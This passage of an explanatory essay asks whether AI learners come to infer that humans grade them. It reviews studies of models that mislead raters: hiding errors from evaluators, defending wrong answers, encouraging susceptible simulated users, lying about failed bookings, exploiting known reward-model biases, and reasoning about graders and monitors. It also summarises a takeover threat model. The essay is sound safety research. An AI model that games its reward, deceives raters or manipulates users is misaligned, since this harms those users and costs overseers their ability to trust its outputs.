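| ANTIQUE | 82.6–85.4% | 30.0% | 49.6–50.9% |

The detector was almost perfect when each judgment contained five ratings. RoBERTa did nearly as well without reading the answers, so the pattern of the ratings was enough to identify machine judgments. When Li and colleagues kept only one of the five ratings in the NeurIPS reviews, the detector's F1 score fell from 97.2% to 72.3%.

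Single comparisons were much harder to classify than groups. On HelpSteer3, the F1 score rose from 63.9% for one comparison to 85.0% for a group of 16. A detector that labeled everything as machine would score 67% if half the groups came from machines, so an F1 score near that level doesn't by itself show that the detector learned anything. However, the detector had learned something, because when given a random human group and a random machine group from HelpSteer3, it scored the machine group higher 73% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

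In HelpSteer3, much of the evidence for telling human judges from machine judges came from how strongly they preferred an answer. When Li and colleagues merged the seven-point scale into three options (first answer, tie, second answer), the F1 score fell from 72.9% to 57.7%. Developers commonly make a similar reduction before training a reward model, so they discard much of what distinguished people from machines in this test.

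The prompted language models did no better than chance at telling human judgments from machine judgments. One version made its own judgments and checked whether the ones being classified were similar. Others received descriptions of how human and machine judgments tend to differ, which the model had derived from labeled examples or from statistics about each dataset. The highest F1 score was 58.7%, on HelpSteer2, but the same version scored only 50.4% on the measure where guessing gives 50%. All the versions used Qwen-3-8B, and a larger model might do better.

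The trained detector, by contrast, depended on many labeled examples. In a separate test on peer reviews, Li and colleagues trained it on only 60 examples, and it scored 64.4%.

### Which machines pass for people

The near-perfect scores also depended on using a limited set of language models. When Li and colleagues mixed judgments from up to ten models, the F1 score on HelpSteer2 fell from 99.8% to 66.9%, even though the detector was trained on the same mixture. The fall was smaller for the NeurIPS reviews, perhaps because the models judged papers in more similar ways. A detector that recognizes one model's judgments may therefore not have learned what distinguishes human judgments from machine judgments in general.

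Larger models were harder to detect than smaller ones from the same family, and reasoning models and specialised judges were harder to detect than standard models. Models with higher LMArena scores also tended to be harder to detect. If that trend has continued, detectors would do worse against newer judges than against the ones in this test, which date from 2025 or earlier.

*Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared LLM judges' agreement with people to people's agreement with one another, using 1,994 items that were each judged by three people. After correction for chance, agreement among people averaged 0.80. Twenty-three LLM judges fell within the human range, and another four agreed with people more than people usually agreed with each other. An observer could be suspicious of those four, but the level of agreement would not distinguish the other 23 from people.

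Li and colleagues also used their detector to study the judges' biases by checking which features most affected its decisions. The complexity rating was especially important on HelpSteer2, and the confidence rating on the NeurIPS reviews. They interpret this as evidence that LLM judges favour complex answers and are overconfident. But a feature's importance only shows that people and machines differ, and people could be the biased ones. The paper's evidence for a bias towards length is also indirect, since the feature it cites measures the distance between grammatically linked words.

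### A formula for detectability

Li and colleagues propose a formula for how easily an observer can tell the two sources apart:

detectability = 1 − exp(−β × m × d × log S × Δ²).

Here m is the number of judgments in the group, d is the number of qualities each judgment rates, and S is the number of points on the scale. Δ is the total variation distance between human and machine judgments, the largest difference between the human and machine probabilities of any set of outcomes. If people choose the longer answer 62% of the time and a machine does 70% of the time, Δ is 0.08. The constant β depends on the dataset and the model.

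The formula correctly predicts that larger groups, more ratings and finer scales help. We can also check how much larger groups help. When human and machine groups are equally common, a detectability of D allows an accuracy of at most (1 + D)/2. If we treat F1 as a rough measure of accuracy, the 63.9% for single HelpSteer3 comparisons corresponds to a detectability of 0.28. The formula then predicts 86% accuracy for groups of four and over 99% for groups of 16, but the detector achieved about 73% and 85%.

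Part of the shortfall may arise because the detector may not make the best use of the evidence. The formula also relies on an approximation meant for large groups, and it overstates the evidence when judgments from one source are correlated.

Treating several ratings in one judgment as independent can cause the opposite error. Suppose people and a machine each give high scores for helpfulness half the time and for coherence half the time. People's two scores are unrelated, while the machine's always match. Neither score alone helps tell them apart, but a judgment with mismatched scores must have come from a person. RoBERTa's success with the scores alone suggests that such relationships between ratings can be very informative.

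The scale term, log S, has a different problem, because a finer scale helps only if people and machines use it differently. Suppose the judges who choose the longer answer 62% and 70% of the time also mark each choice as slight, clear or strong. If both sources use each grade at the same rate, whichever answer they choose, the grades add no evidence, because a strong preference for the longer answer has the same likelihood ratio as a slight one. Yet moving from two options to six multiplies log S by 2.6, so the formula treats the same number of labels as 2.6 times as much evidence.

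If people and machines grade their preferences differently, merging the grades can remove more evidence than the formula's scale term, log S, suggests. Reducing HelpSteer3's scale from seven points to three cuts log S by 44%. If Δ stayed the same, a group of four comparisons on the three-point scale should still be easier to classify than one comparison on the seven-point scale. But the detector scored 57.7% on the groups of four and 63.9% on the single comparisons, probably because merging the grades also reduced Δ.

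### Two sample sizes

An observer who knows exactly how two sources behave can do without the formula and calculate the evidence directly. Take the rater and the flipping machine from the earlier discussion of inconsistency. The rater errs on 12% of easy comparisons and 45% of close ones, while the machine errs on 28% of each. If the rater made the labels and half the comparisons are easy, the log-likelihood ratio grows on average by

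0.5 × [0.12 × ln(0.12/0.28) + 0.88 × ln(0.88/0.72)] + 0.5 × [0.45 × ln(0.45/0.28) + 0.55 × ln(0.55/0.72)] ≈ 0.070 per comparison.

The observer therefore needs about 65 comparisons to reach odds of 100 to 1. This assumes the observer knows which answers are better and which comparisons are close.

Differences in taste usually take longer to establish. With the invented figures of 62% for people and 70% for a machine, human labels add on average

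0.62 × ln(0.62/0.70) + 0.38 × ln(0.38/0.30) ≈ 0.0146 per comparison,

so odds of 100 to 1 take about 316 comparisons. If an observer had ten independent clues of this strength in every comparison, about 32 comparisons would be enough, although real clues overlap.

The second calculation is also sensitive to the assumed human rate. If these raters actually chose the longer answer 66% of the time, the evidence would hardly favor either a human or a machine, however many labels the observer collected. If they chose it 73% of the time, as MultiPref's raters did when one answer was much longer, about 190 labels would wrongly persuade the observer at 100 to 1 that a machine had made them. To avoid such mistakes, an observer needs examples from the same kind of rater doing the same kind of task.

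### Raters who use language models

The labels that people submit may not be their own. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) hired workers in June 2023 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to summarise medical abstracts. They trained a classifier to recognise ChatGPT's summaries and applied it to 46 new ones. It classified 21 (46%) as machine-made, or 15 (33%) when they required at least 98% confidence. Workers had typed five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labelled all five as human.

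On the same task on Prolific a month later, estimated language model use was about a third. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) tested ways to reduce this use in a second experiment with 720 workers. Asking workers directly not to use language models, and showing them the abstract as an image that they couldn't copy, lowered the estimate from 27.6% to 15.9%. Workers' own reports were unreliable, as only 11 of the 31 whom strict checks had identified as using a language model admitted it.

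Newer estimates of language model use vary widely between platforms. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in July and August 2025, and recorded what they copied and pasted. In the basic survey, they suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk of using a language model. Each figure comes from about 50 people, and nobody knows for certain who used one. Many of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together. Xu and Malkin cite other recent estimates of 21% to 34%, based on self-reports and analyses of writing.

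All these estimates concern written answers, and people may have less reason to use a language model when they only have to click A or B. Xu and Malkin found some evidence that participants suspected of using a language model answered multiple-choice questions themselves. Only 67.4% of them passed a simple comprehension question, compared with 90.9% of other participants. All three chatbots the researchers tested answered it correctly. The suspected users may therefore have pasted in their written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest. A rater who has to compare two long reports might still be tempted to ask a chatbot which is better.

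If raters copy machine judgments, the fingerprint weakens. Suppose 30% of the human labels in the length example are copied from the machine that chooses the longer answer 70% of the time. The pool's rate rises from 62% to 64.4%, and the number of comparisons needed for odds of 100 to 1 doubles to about 640. Copying can also contaminate a detector's training data. Li and colleagues treated all the original labels in their four datasets as human, but one of their reasons for building a detector was that reviewers at AI conferences increasingly use language models.

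### Finding copied labels without marked examples

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to look for copied labels without examples marked as human or machine. It assumes that careful raters notice some of the same things about an answer, including things that a language model misses.

The person running the project first has a language model label the questions, then groups them by label. Within each group, the method measures how often a rater agrees with another rater on the same question and subtracts how often their answers match on different questions.

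Suppose the model prefers A on every comparison in a set, and careful raters choose A on 70% of them. Two careful raters' answers to different comparisons would match 58% of the time by chance. If they agree on 66% of the comparisons they share, their score is the difference, 0.08. A rater who copies the model always chooses A, so their answers match a careful rater's 70% of the time on both shared and different comparisons, and their score is zero.

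Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 10,461 comparisons, each judged by four people, after replacing some of the raters with simulated cheaters. Some cheaters copied GPT-4's labels, while others answered at random or mostly gave the most common label. On average, the method scored a randomly chosen original rater above a randomly chosen cheater 85% of the time, compared with 65% to 70% for four standard methods. Some of the original raters may also have cheated, so the method's true performance could differ somewhat.

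The method works much better if the project's owner guesses which model the cheaters used. When Zhang and colleagues compared labels from different language models, the labels often shared information that the owner's model did not account for. Two raters who copied the same unexpected model could therefore look like careful people who had noticed the same things. A rater who formed an honest opinion and then combined it with a model's answer could also escape detection.

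Zhang and colleagues' method and Li and colleagues' detector both need the labels, which a learner that receives only rewards doesn't have. Zhang and colleagues' method also needs several raters per question and a record of which labels came from the same rater.

### Programs that imitate human mistakes

In research on games and robots, machine judgments can be hard to tell from human ones because programs often deliberately imitate human raters. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of simulated teachers for testing methods that learn from preferences. Collecting human labels for every test would be too slow, but a program that always picks the clip with the higher true reward is unrealistically reliable. The simulated teachers instead follow the Bradley–Terry model, using each clip's total true reward as its score. Their reliability can be adjusted from pure guessing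 to perfect choices.

Lee and colleagues can then add other human weaknesses:

- A short-sighted teacher gives less weight to earlier moments in a clip. In their tests, a reward ten steps before the end counted about 35% as much as one at the end.
- A careless teacher reverses 10% of its choices.
- Other teachers call a tie when two clips are similar, or refuse to choose when both are poor.

They tested these weaknesses one at a time and acknowledge that one alone may not accurately model a person, but the program can easily combine them.

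Two learning methods, tested on simulated walking and object-handling tasks, generally did well when the teacher was perfect, skipped questions or declared ties. They often did badly when the teacher made mistakes or chose at random between similar clips. Slow progress is therefore a sign of unreliable labels, which either a person or a program can produce.

The more often systems are trained with simulated teachers, the more evidence an observer needs to conclude that a human made the judgments. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) used preferences generated from the game score to speed up its experiments, and the practice is common. If 99 out of 100 game-playing systems trained on preferences had simulated teachers, evidence favouring a human by 100 to 1 would leave an observer only about 50% sure that a person was involved.

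Christiano and colleagues compared labels from humans and from a program on simulated robot tasks and Atari games. On the robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, depending on the task. A learner could not reliably identify human raters from its own rate of progress, because half as many labels from a program might cause the same delay.

A mismatch between a learned reward and the true reward does not show that people supplied the labels, because a reward learned from a program's labels can also differ from the true one in ways that affect behaviour. In the paper's experiments, simulated robots trained with 1,400 program labels did slightly better on average than robots trained directly on the true reward, possibly because the learned reward gave more useful guidance during training.

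## Whether a learner would infer that humans grade it

A detector of human judgments works on a question that its builders chose, with marked examples of both possible answers. Nobody sets a learner this question. It trains to earn reward, and anything it comes to represent about its raters is a by-product. For a learner to conclude that humans grade it, four conditions have to hold:

- a trace of the raters reaches it;
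- evidence from that trace can build up over many updates;
- people are among the explanations it can represent;
- representing them earns it more reward.

The learner usually picks up the tastes that raters share, but not their names, timing or individual mistakes. The remaining conditions for inferring that humans grade it are harder to meet, especially for a system that knows only one subject.

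### What an update keeps

In most RLHF, the learner never observes its reward. The training algorithm uses it to adjust the learner's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. In its simplest form, the adjustment is

change in weights = step size × (reward − baseline) × gradient of log p(answer).

The baseline is the reward the learner typically earns, and the gradient is the direction of weight change that would make the answer more probable. An answer that earns more than the baseline therefore becomes more likely, and the algorithm then discards the reward.

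Suppose one source always gives a certain answer 1 point, and another tosses a coin and gives it 0 or 2. The reward appears in the formula only as a multiplier, so the average adjustment is the same for both. The coin makes training more erratic, but it doesn't push the learner towards any particular behaviour. The same is true of a rater's inconsistency, even though someone with repeated labels could measure it. Many algorithms also train a network to predict the reward, usually by minimising squared error. That network learns the average too, because the average minimises squared error.

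Raters' average preferences do affect the learner, for example by giving it a habit of writing long answers, but the habit contains no information about how many labels supported it or where they came from. To infer that humans grade it, a learner would probably need to receive past rewards as input or have a memory that persists across many rewards. A robot with a live trainer could have both.

### When a concept of people pays

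Training favours learning about raters only to the extent that it helps the learner predict or increase its reward. Suppose a reward model adds half a point to every long answer. A learner that always writes long answers already gets the full bonus, so having a concept of busy readers who are impressed by length would not increase its reward further.

Now consider a system that trains only on mathematics, with people judging its proofs. If it can check proofs and compare its rewards, it might find that

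reward = validity + 0.3 × length + noise

fits them well. It has then discovered a noisy judge that favours length. The hypothesis that this judge is a person adds no predictions, because the system has no information about what people are like. Both hypotheses give every reward the same probability, so the log-likelihood ratio between them stays at zero however long the system trains.

A language model has trained on text about people, and probably on text about chatbots that people rate. Suppose this background puts the odds that people supplied its reward at 20 to 1. A fingerprint that is twice as probable with human raters as without them would raise the odds to 40 to 1, which hardly changes what the model already treated as likely. People who reward length often reward confidence and agreement too, so a model that attributes its reward to people also has a reason to try flattery before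 anyone has rewarded it. The mathematics system would have to find each of these preferences by trial and error. But knowing about people does not guarantee recognising their judgments, since prompted language models could not tell human judgments from machine ones.

A game-playing system might infer that an agent grades it without being able to tell whether that agent is human. It has to deal with opponents who have aims and look only a few moves ahead, so it could represent a short-sighted rater as a weak player who awards points. That model would fit a human and a program that evaluates positions three moves ahead equally well.

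### Recognising a judge without knowing what it wants

It may seem that a learner has to work out what its raters want before it can recognise them as people. Working out what people want from their behaviour is harder than it looks, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove. They describe a person by two things: a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. The resulting behaviour, or policy, is

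π = p(R).

Even an agent that can predict everything a person will do cannot recover the person's decision procedure p and reward function R from their policy π. Three absurd accounts fit any behaviour perfectly. The person may be fully rational and want to do exactly what they do, they may be fully irrational and always choose what they want least, or they may want nothing and simply act that way.

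Preferring the simplest account does not help. Since anyone with p and R can compute π by applying one to the other, no account can be much shorter than a description of π itself. Each of the absurd accounts consists of π and a short instruction, so all three are close to the minimum length. A realistic account, which lists a person's values and biases separately, is probably longer. It also has a twin of about the same length, in which the person wants the opposite of everything and plans in the opposite way:

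(−p)(−R) = p(R).

The mistake could be serious. Whatever an agent does to serve the person, there is some reward function under which its regret, the value it could have gained by acting differently, is at least half the largest possible. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the argument about length depends on a "reasonable" computer language, because someone could design a language in which the true account is the shortest. They also note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational. They conclude that people share assumptions about values and reasoning that an agent cannot learn from behaviour alone, so its designers would have to build them in.

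A learner could recognise human raters without separating their preferences from their biases. A rater who often picks the longer answer may value detail or may mistake length for effort, and both explanations predict the same labels. To tell a person from a machine, the learner only has to compare how each would behave. If people choose longer answers less often than a machine does, each choice is evidence of its source, and the strength of that evidence doesn't depend on whether people value length or are fooled by it.

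A learner can also exploit patterns in raters' choices, raising its reward by predicting what they will choose without knowing what would be good for them. The distinction between preferences and biases matters if the system is supposed to serve its raters, but their labels don't show which is which.

### Misleading people without a model of them

A learner may not need to predict raters explicitly. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses raters who see only part of what a system does. In one example, an assistant installs two pieces of software and the second installation fails. The rater values the attempt at −4 if the log shows the error, but at +1 if the assistant uses a command that suppresses error messages, because the rater then sees only the success. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the rater prefers the attempt with the hidden error more than 99% of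 the time.

RLHF trains the learner to do what looks best to the rater. Lang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, if this behaviour isn't truly the best available, it must make results look better than they are, sacrifice some value to make a good impression, or both. The proof does not require the learner to have an internal representation of the rater. Training makes hiding errors more common because it earns more reward.

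Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured a similar effect on real people. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write Python programs. They gave 35 people recruited online up to three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students up to ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from a model before or after RLHF.

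| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' errors | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model from Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the models were right. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. The question-answering model became better at inventing evidence and at defending wrong answers consistently. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. The flaws in the reward therefore probably caused the misleading behaviour.

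The programming model is especially informative because its reward contained no human labels. Wen and colleagues had noticed in a pilot study that people checked programs with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. This reward correlated with evaluators' judgments (0.59) almost as well as the evaluators' judgments correlated with one another (0.63). After training, the model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote, even though the model had never trained on those tests. In one example, its program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's full set of tests, while the original model's passed 58.3%.

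Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict and exploit the tests people write. A simpler explanation is that a program tuned to pass simple tests will pass other simple tests, whoever writes them. People and the two-test reward missed the same kind of error, so the model could exploit people's weakness even though no person supplied its reward.

They also tried a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. It identified flawed programs from a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly, but did little better than chance on the model from this experiment. The probe was used to detect bad programs, so its failure isn't evidence about whether the model represented its evaluators.

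### Different behaviour for different users

A learner has more to gain from representing its raters if they differ and it can tell them apart. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist, and users told it about temptations such as drugs or theft. Most users rewarded sound advice, but a minority rewarded encouragement to give in. The descriptions of this minority implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot.

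Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving the others appropriate advice. Targeting them increases the average reward. Suppose 98% of users rate honest advice +1 and encouragement −1, and the other 2% do the reverse. Being honest with everyone earns 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 on average, while being honest with the majority and encouraging the rest earns 1. If nothing in the conversation distinguishes the two groups, the learner cannot get the extra 0.04 and does best by being honest with everyone.

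The model still targeted susceptible users when their descriptions did not call them gullible, so it could connect other cues with the reward. Williams and colleagues also asked a model to reason in a private scratchpad, which it had not used during training. Its reasoning about the same user changed with the user's traits, and it seemed able to refer to the traits that explained its behaviour. They suggest that it may have picked up a fact that its training implied but never stated. If so, evidence about the raters built up over many updates into something the model could put into words. But they also point out that written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer.

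This experiment comes closer than Wen and colleagues' to showing that a model represents its raters, since the model's behaviour depended on who would rate it. It does not show that a model can recognise humans, because other language models played all the users. A model that concluded people were rating it would have been wrong.

The model also received a description of the user it was talking to. Williams and colleagues note that models usually have no information about hired raters, so they can exploit only weaknesses that are common across the pool. Raters who write their own prompts are an exception.

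Learners can also adapt when developers add another judge. In a second setting, the chatbot's ticket-booking tool failed, and it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When Williams and colleagues used a language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but began to talk users out of travelling, which the filter often missed. Trial and error can produce such a change even if the chatbot has no representation of the filter.

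### Learning about a grader from documents

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested what a model does when it has explicit information about its grader. They continued training Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented articles, memos and chat logs about 52 fictional biases in reward models. For instance, according to these documents, reward models favour recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong. They then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of the biases and left out the other five.

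The model began to exploit the five held-out biases too. In another test, it received several news articles, one of which reported a new bias, such as a liking for unnecessary code blocks. It then answered a question about a different article. As training progressed, the model increasingly applied the new bias in its answers, and did so more often than when the article described the biases of another group, such as mathematicians.

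This result distinguishes a learner that tries to satisfy its grader from one that repeats whatever earned reward, because only the first has a reason to change when it reads about a new bias. When Marks and colleagues skipped the documents, the model showed much less of this behaviour, so information about the grader had helped it generalise from 47 separate habits to a broader aim of pleasing reward models.

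The experiment shows that a model's concept of its grader can affect its behaviour and be useful in new situations. But the model learned about the biases from documents and did not have to infer them from reward. The biases were also those of reward models, so a model could exploit them without any view on whether people supplied the original labels.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the experiment with a Llama model and direct preference optimization, and again found that the model exploited held-out biases. Using a sparse autoencoder, they also found a feature that was active both when the model exploited a bias and when it processed the documents about those biases. This suggests that the model had connected the two, and is more direct evidence of an internal link than behaviour alone. However, the feature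 was also active in the original model on chemistry and other technical text, so it is not a dedicated representation of a grader.

### Models that reason about grading

Newer evidence comes from models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, examined part of the reinforcement learning that OpenAI used to improve o3's capabilities, before any safety training. As training progressed, the model reasoned more about how its environment might reward, grade or monitor it. In alignment tests, the share of samples in which it remarked that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although it had not trained on these kinds of tests. Reasoning about oversight also increased where total reasoning length stayed about the same, so longer reasoning did not explain the trend.

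In its reasoning, the model considered many possible graders, including hidden tests, monitors that could see its tool use, a language model that scored how believable an answer was, and a program that checked for keywords. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that a model can be wrong about its grader. GPT-5, for example, sometimes recognised that it was in an evaluation but attributed it to the wrong organisation. Such reasoning was rare in ordinary use, appearing in about 0.03% of turns in a sample of ChatGPT conversations.

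A model may also act on beliefs about its grader without writing them down. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, therefore changed what a model believed and watched what it did. They trained one copy on documents which said that the grader rewards a certain coding style while another authority, such as the user, prefers the opposite style. A second copy trained on documents with the two preferences swapped. Their measure is

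grader gap = (use of the style when the grader likes it) − (use of the style when the grader dislikes it).

If the first copy used the style 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model influenced by neither authority would have a gap of zero.

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to successive versions of a model from an o3 training run. The gap tended to grow as training continued, while the model's preferences between other authorities changed much less. In two tests of honesty, the late version's behaviour depended much more on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task. The measure seems to work as intended, since it rose from 33 to 86 points for an open model that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in its reward.

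They also cite Anthropic's findings about its own models. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. Claude Fable 5 increasingly tracked whether it could exploit its environment for reward, and this sometimes affected its behaviour.

Together these results are good evidence that training can lead language models to represent graders and act on their beliefs about them. They don't show that the models infer that their graders are human, because the documents in the coding test described automated graders and o3's guesses included programs and language models. To test this directly, researchers could train one learner on labels from humans and a matching learner on labels from machines with similar preferences and error rates, then check whether the two represent their graders differently.

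Højmark and colleagues also warn that a learner can exploit its reward without thinking about the grader. For example, a coding model might learn to skip difficult tests because doing so has earned reward before. It could learn this without any concept of a grader, human or otherwise.

### How long ignorance could last

Kumar and Garrabrant hoped that some systems could do without models of humans. Paul Christiano doubts that hiding information about humans from a system would be a safe way to achieve this. In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021), he considers a system that people train to answer questions. They want it to answer honestly, but it may earn just as much reward by predicting what a person would say. If it knows nothing about people, it has no ready-made model of them to use for such predictions.

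Christiano expects information to leak anyway, because human artefacts reveal how people reason and which concepts they find natural. A system might use this information to become something between an honest answerer and a predictor of human answers. He thinks moderate leakage might be fine but would make him uncomfortable, and he worries about any safety method that depends on hiding a fixed set of facts from an increasingly sophisticated system. He also describes another way the same failure could occur, in which the system learns to translate its own picture of the world into the human one. The question-and-answer training already contains enough information for that.

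But Christiano concedes that hiding information about humans would break his particular arguments for why the problem is hard. He could imagine returning to this approach if others failed. For now he prefers methods that would work even if the system had a good model of people and of its own training.

One proposal in the discussion below the essay is to train a system to forget what it has learned about humans, using an adversary that tries to extract those facts from its internal states. Success is hard to measure because an adversary that already knows about people can answer questions about them without extracting anything from the system. Developers also can't repeat the training in many worlds where people are different to see whether the system's internal states change with them.

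Ajeya Cotra expects capable learners to model their training in detail. In the appendices to *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), Cotra imagines a company training an AI called Alex on a wide range of tasks with human feedback. The company could vary its raters to try to keep Alex from exploiting any one group's biases. Cotra grants that this could make Alex less certain about who is rating it, and so less manipulative in some cases, but she doesn't expect Alex to forget that people are training it. Alex could look for clues about the kind of person likely to evaluate each task, and use tactics such as flattery that work on almost everyone.

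Cotra wrote in 2022 that models were not yet aware enough of their situation to do this. The o3 results suggest that later models have some of this awareness. However, her argument is about a broadly trained system, and she thinks a narrower one might do well with simple rules based on what worked before. She also considers it conceivable, though difficult, to design a narrow training programme in which honest and helpful behaviour always earns the most reward.

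This supports the case that a domain-restricted learner would not infer that humans grade it. It would usually have no record of its rewards and no information about people, and a concept of people would usually not help it. It could explain everything it observed by assuming a noisy judge with a few preferences.

The case is weaker if the domain contains human work. A mathematics system that trains on published proofs could learn which steps authors leave out, and so which steps readers find obvious. If raters reward clarity, this information helps the system predict its reward, so training would favour keeping it. The system might then build a detailed model of a reader who loses track of long arguments and misses certain errors. It could use that model to mislead its raters even if it never represented them as human.
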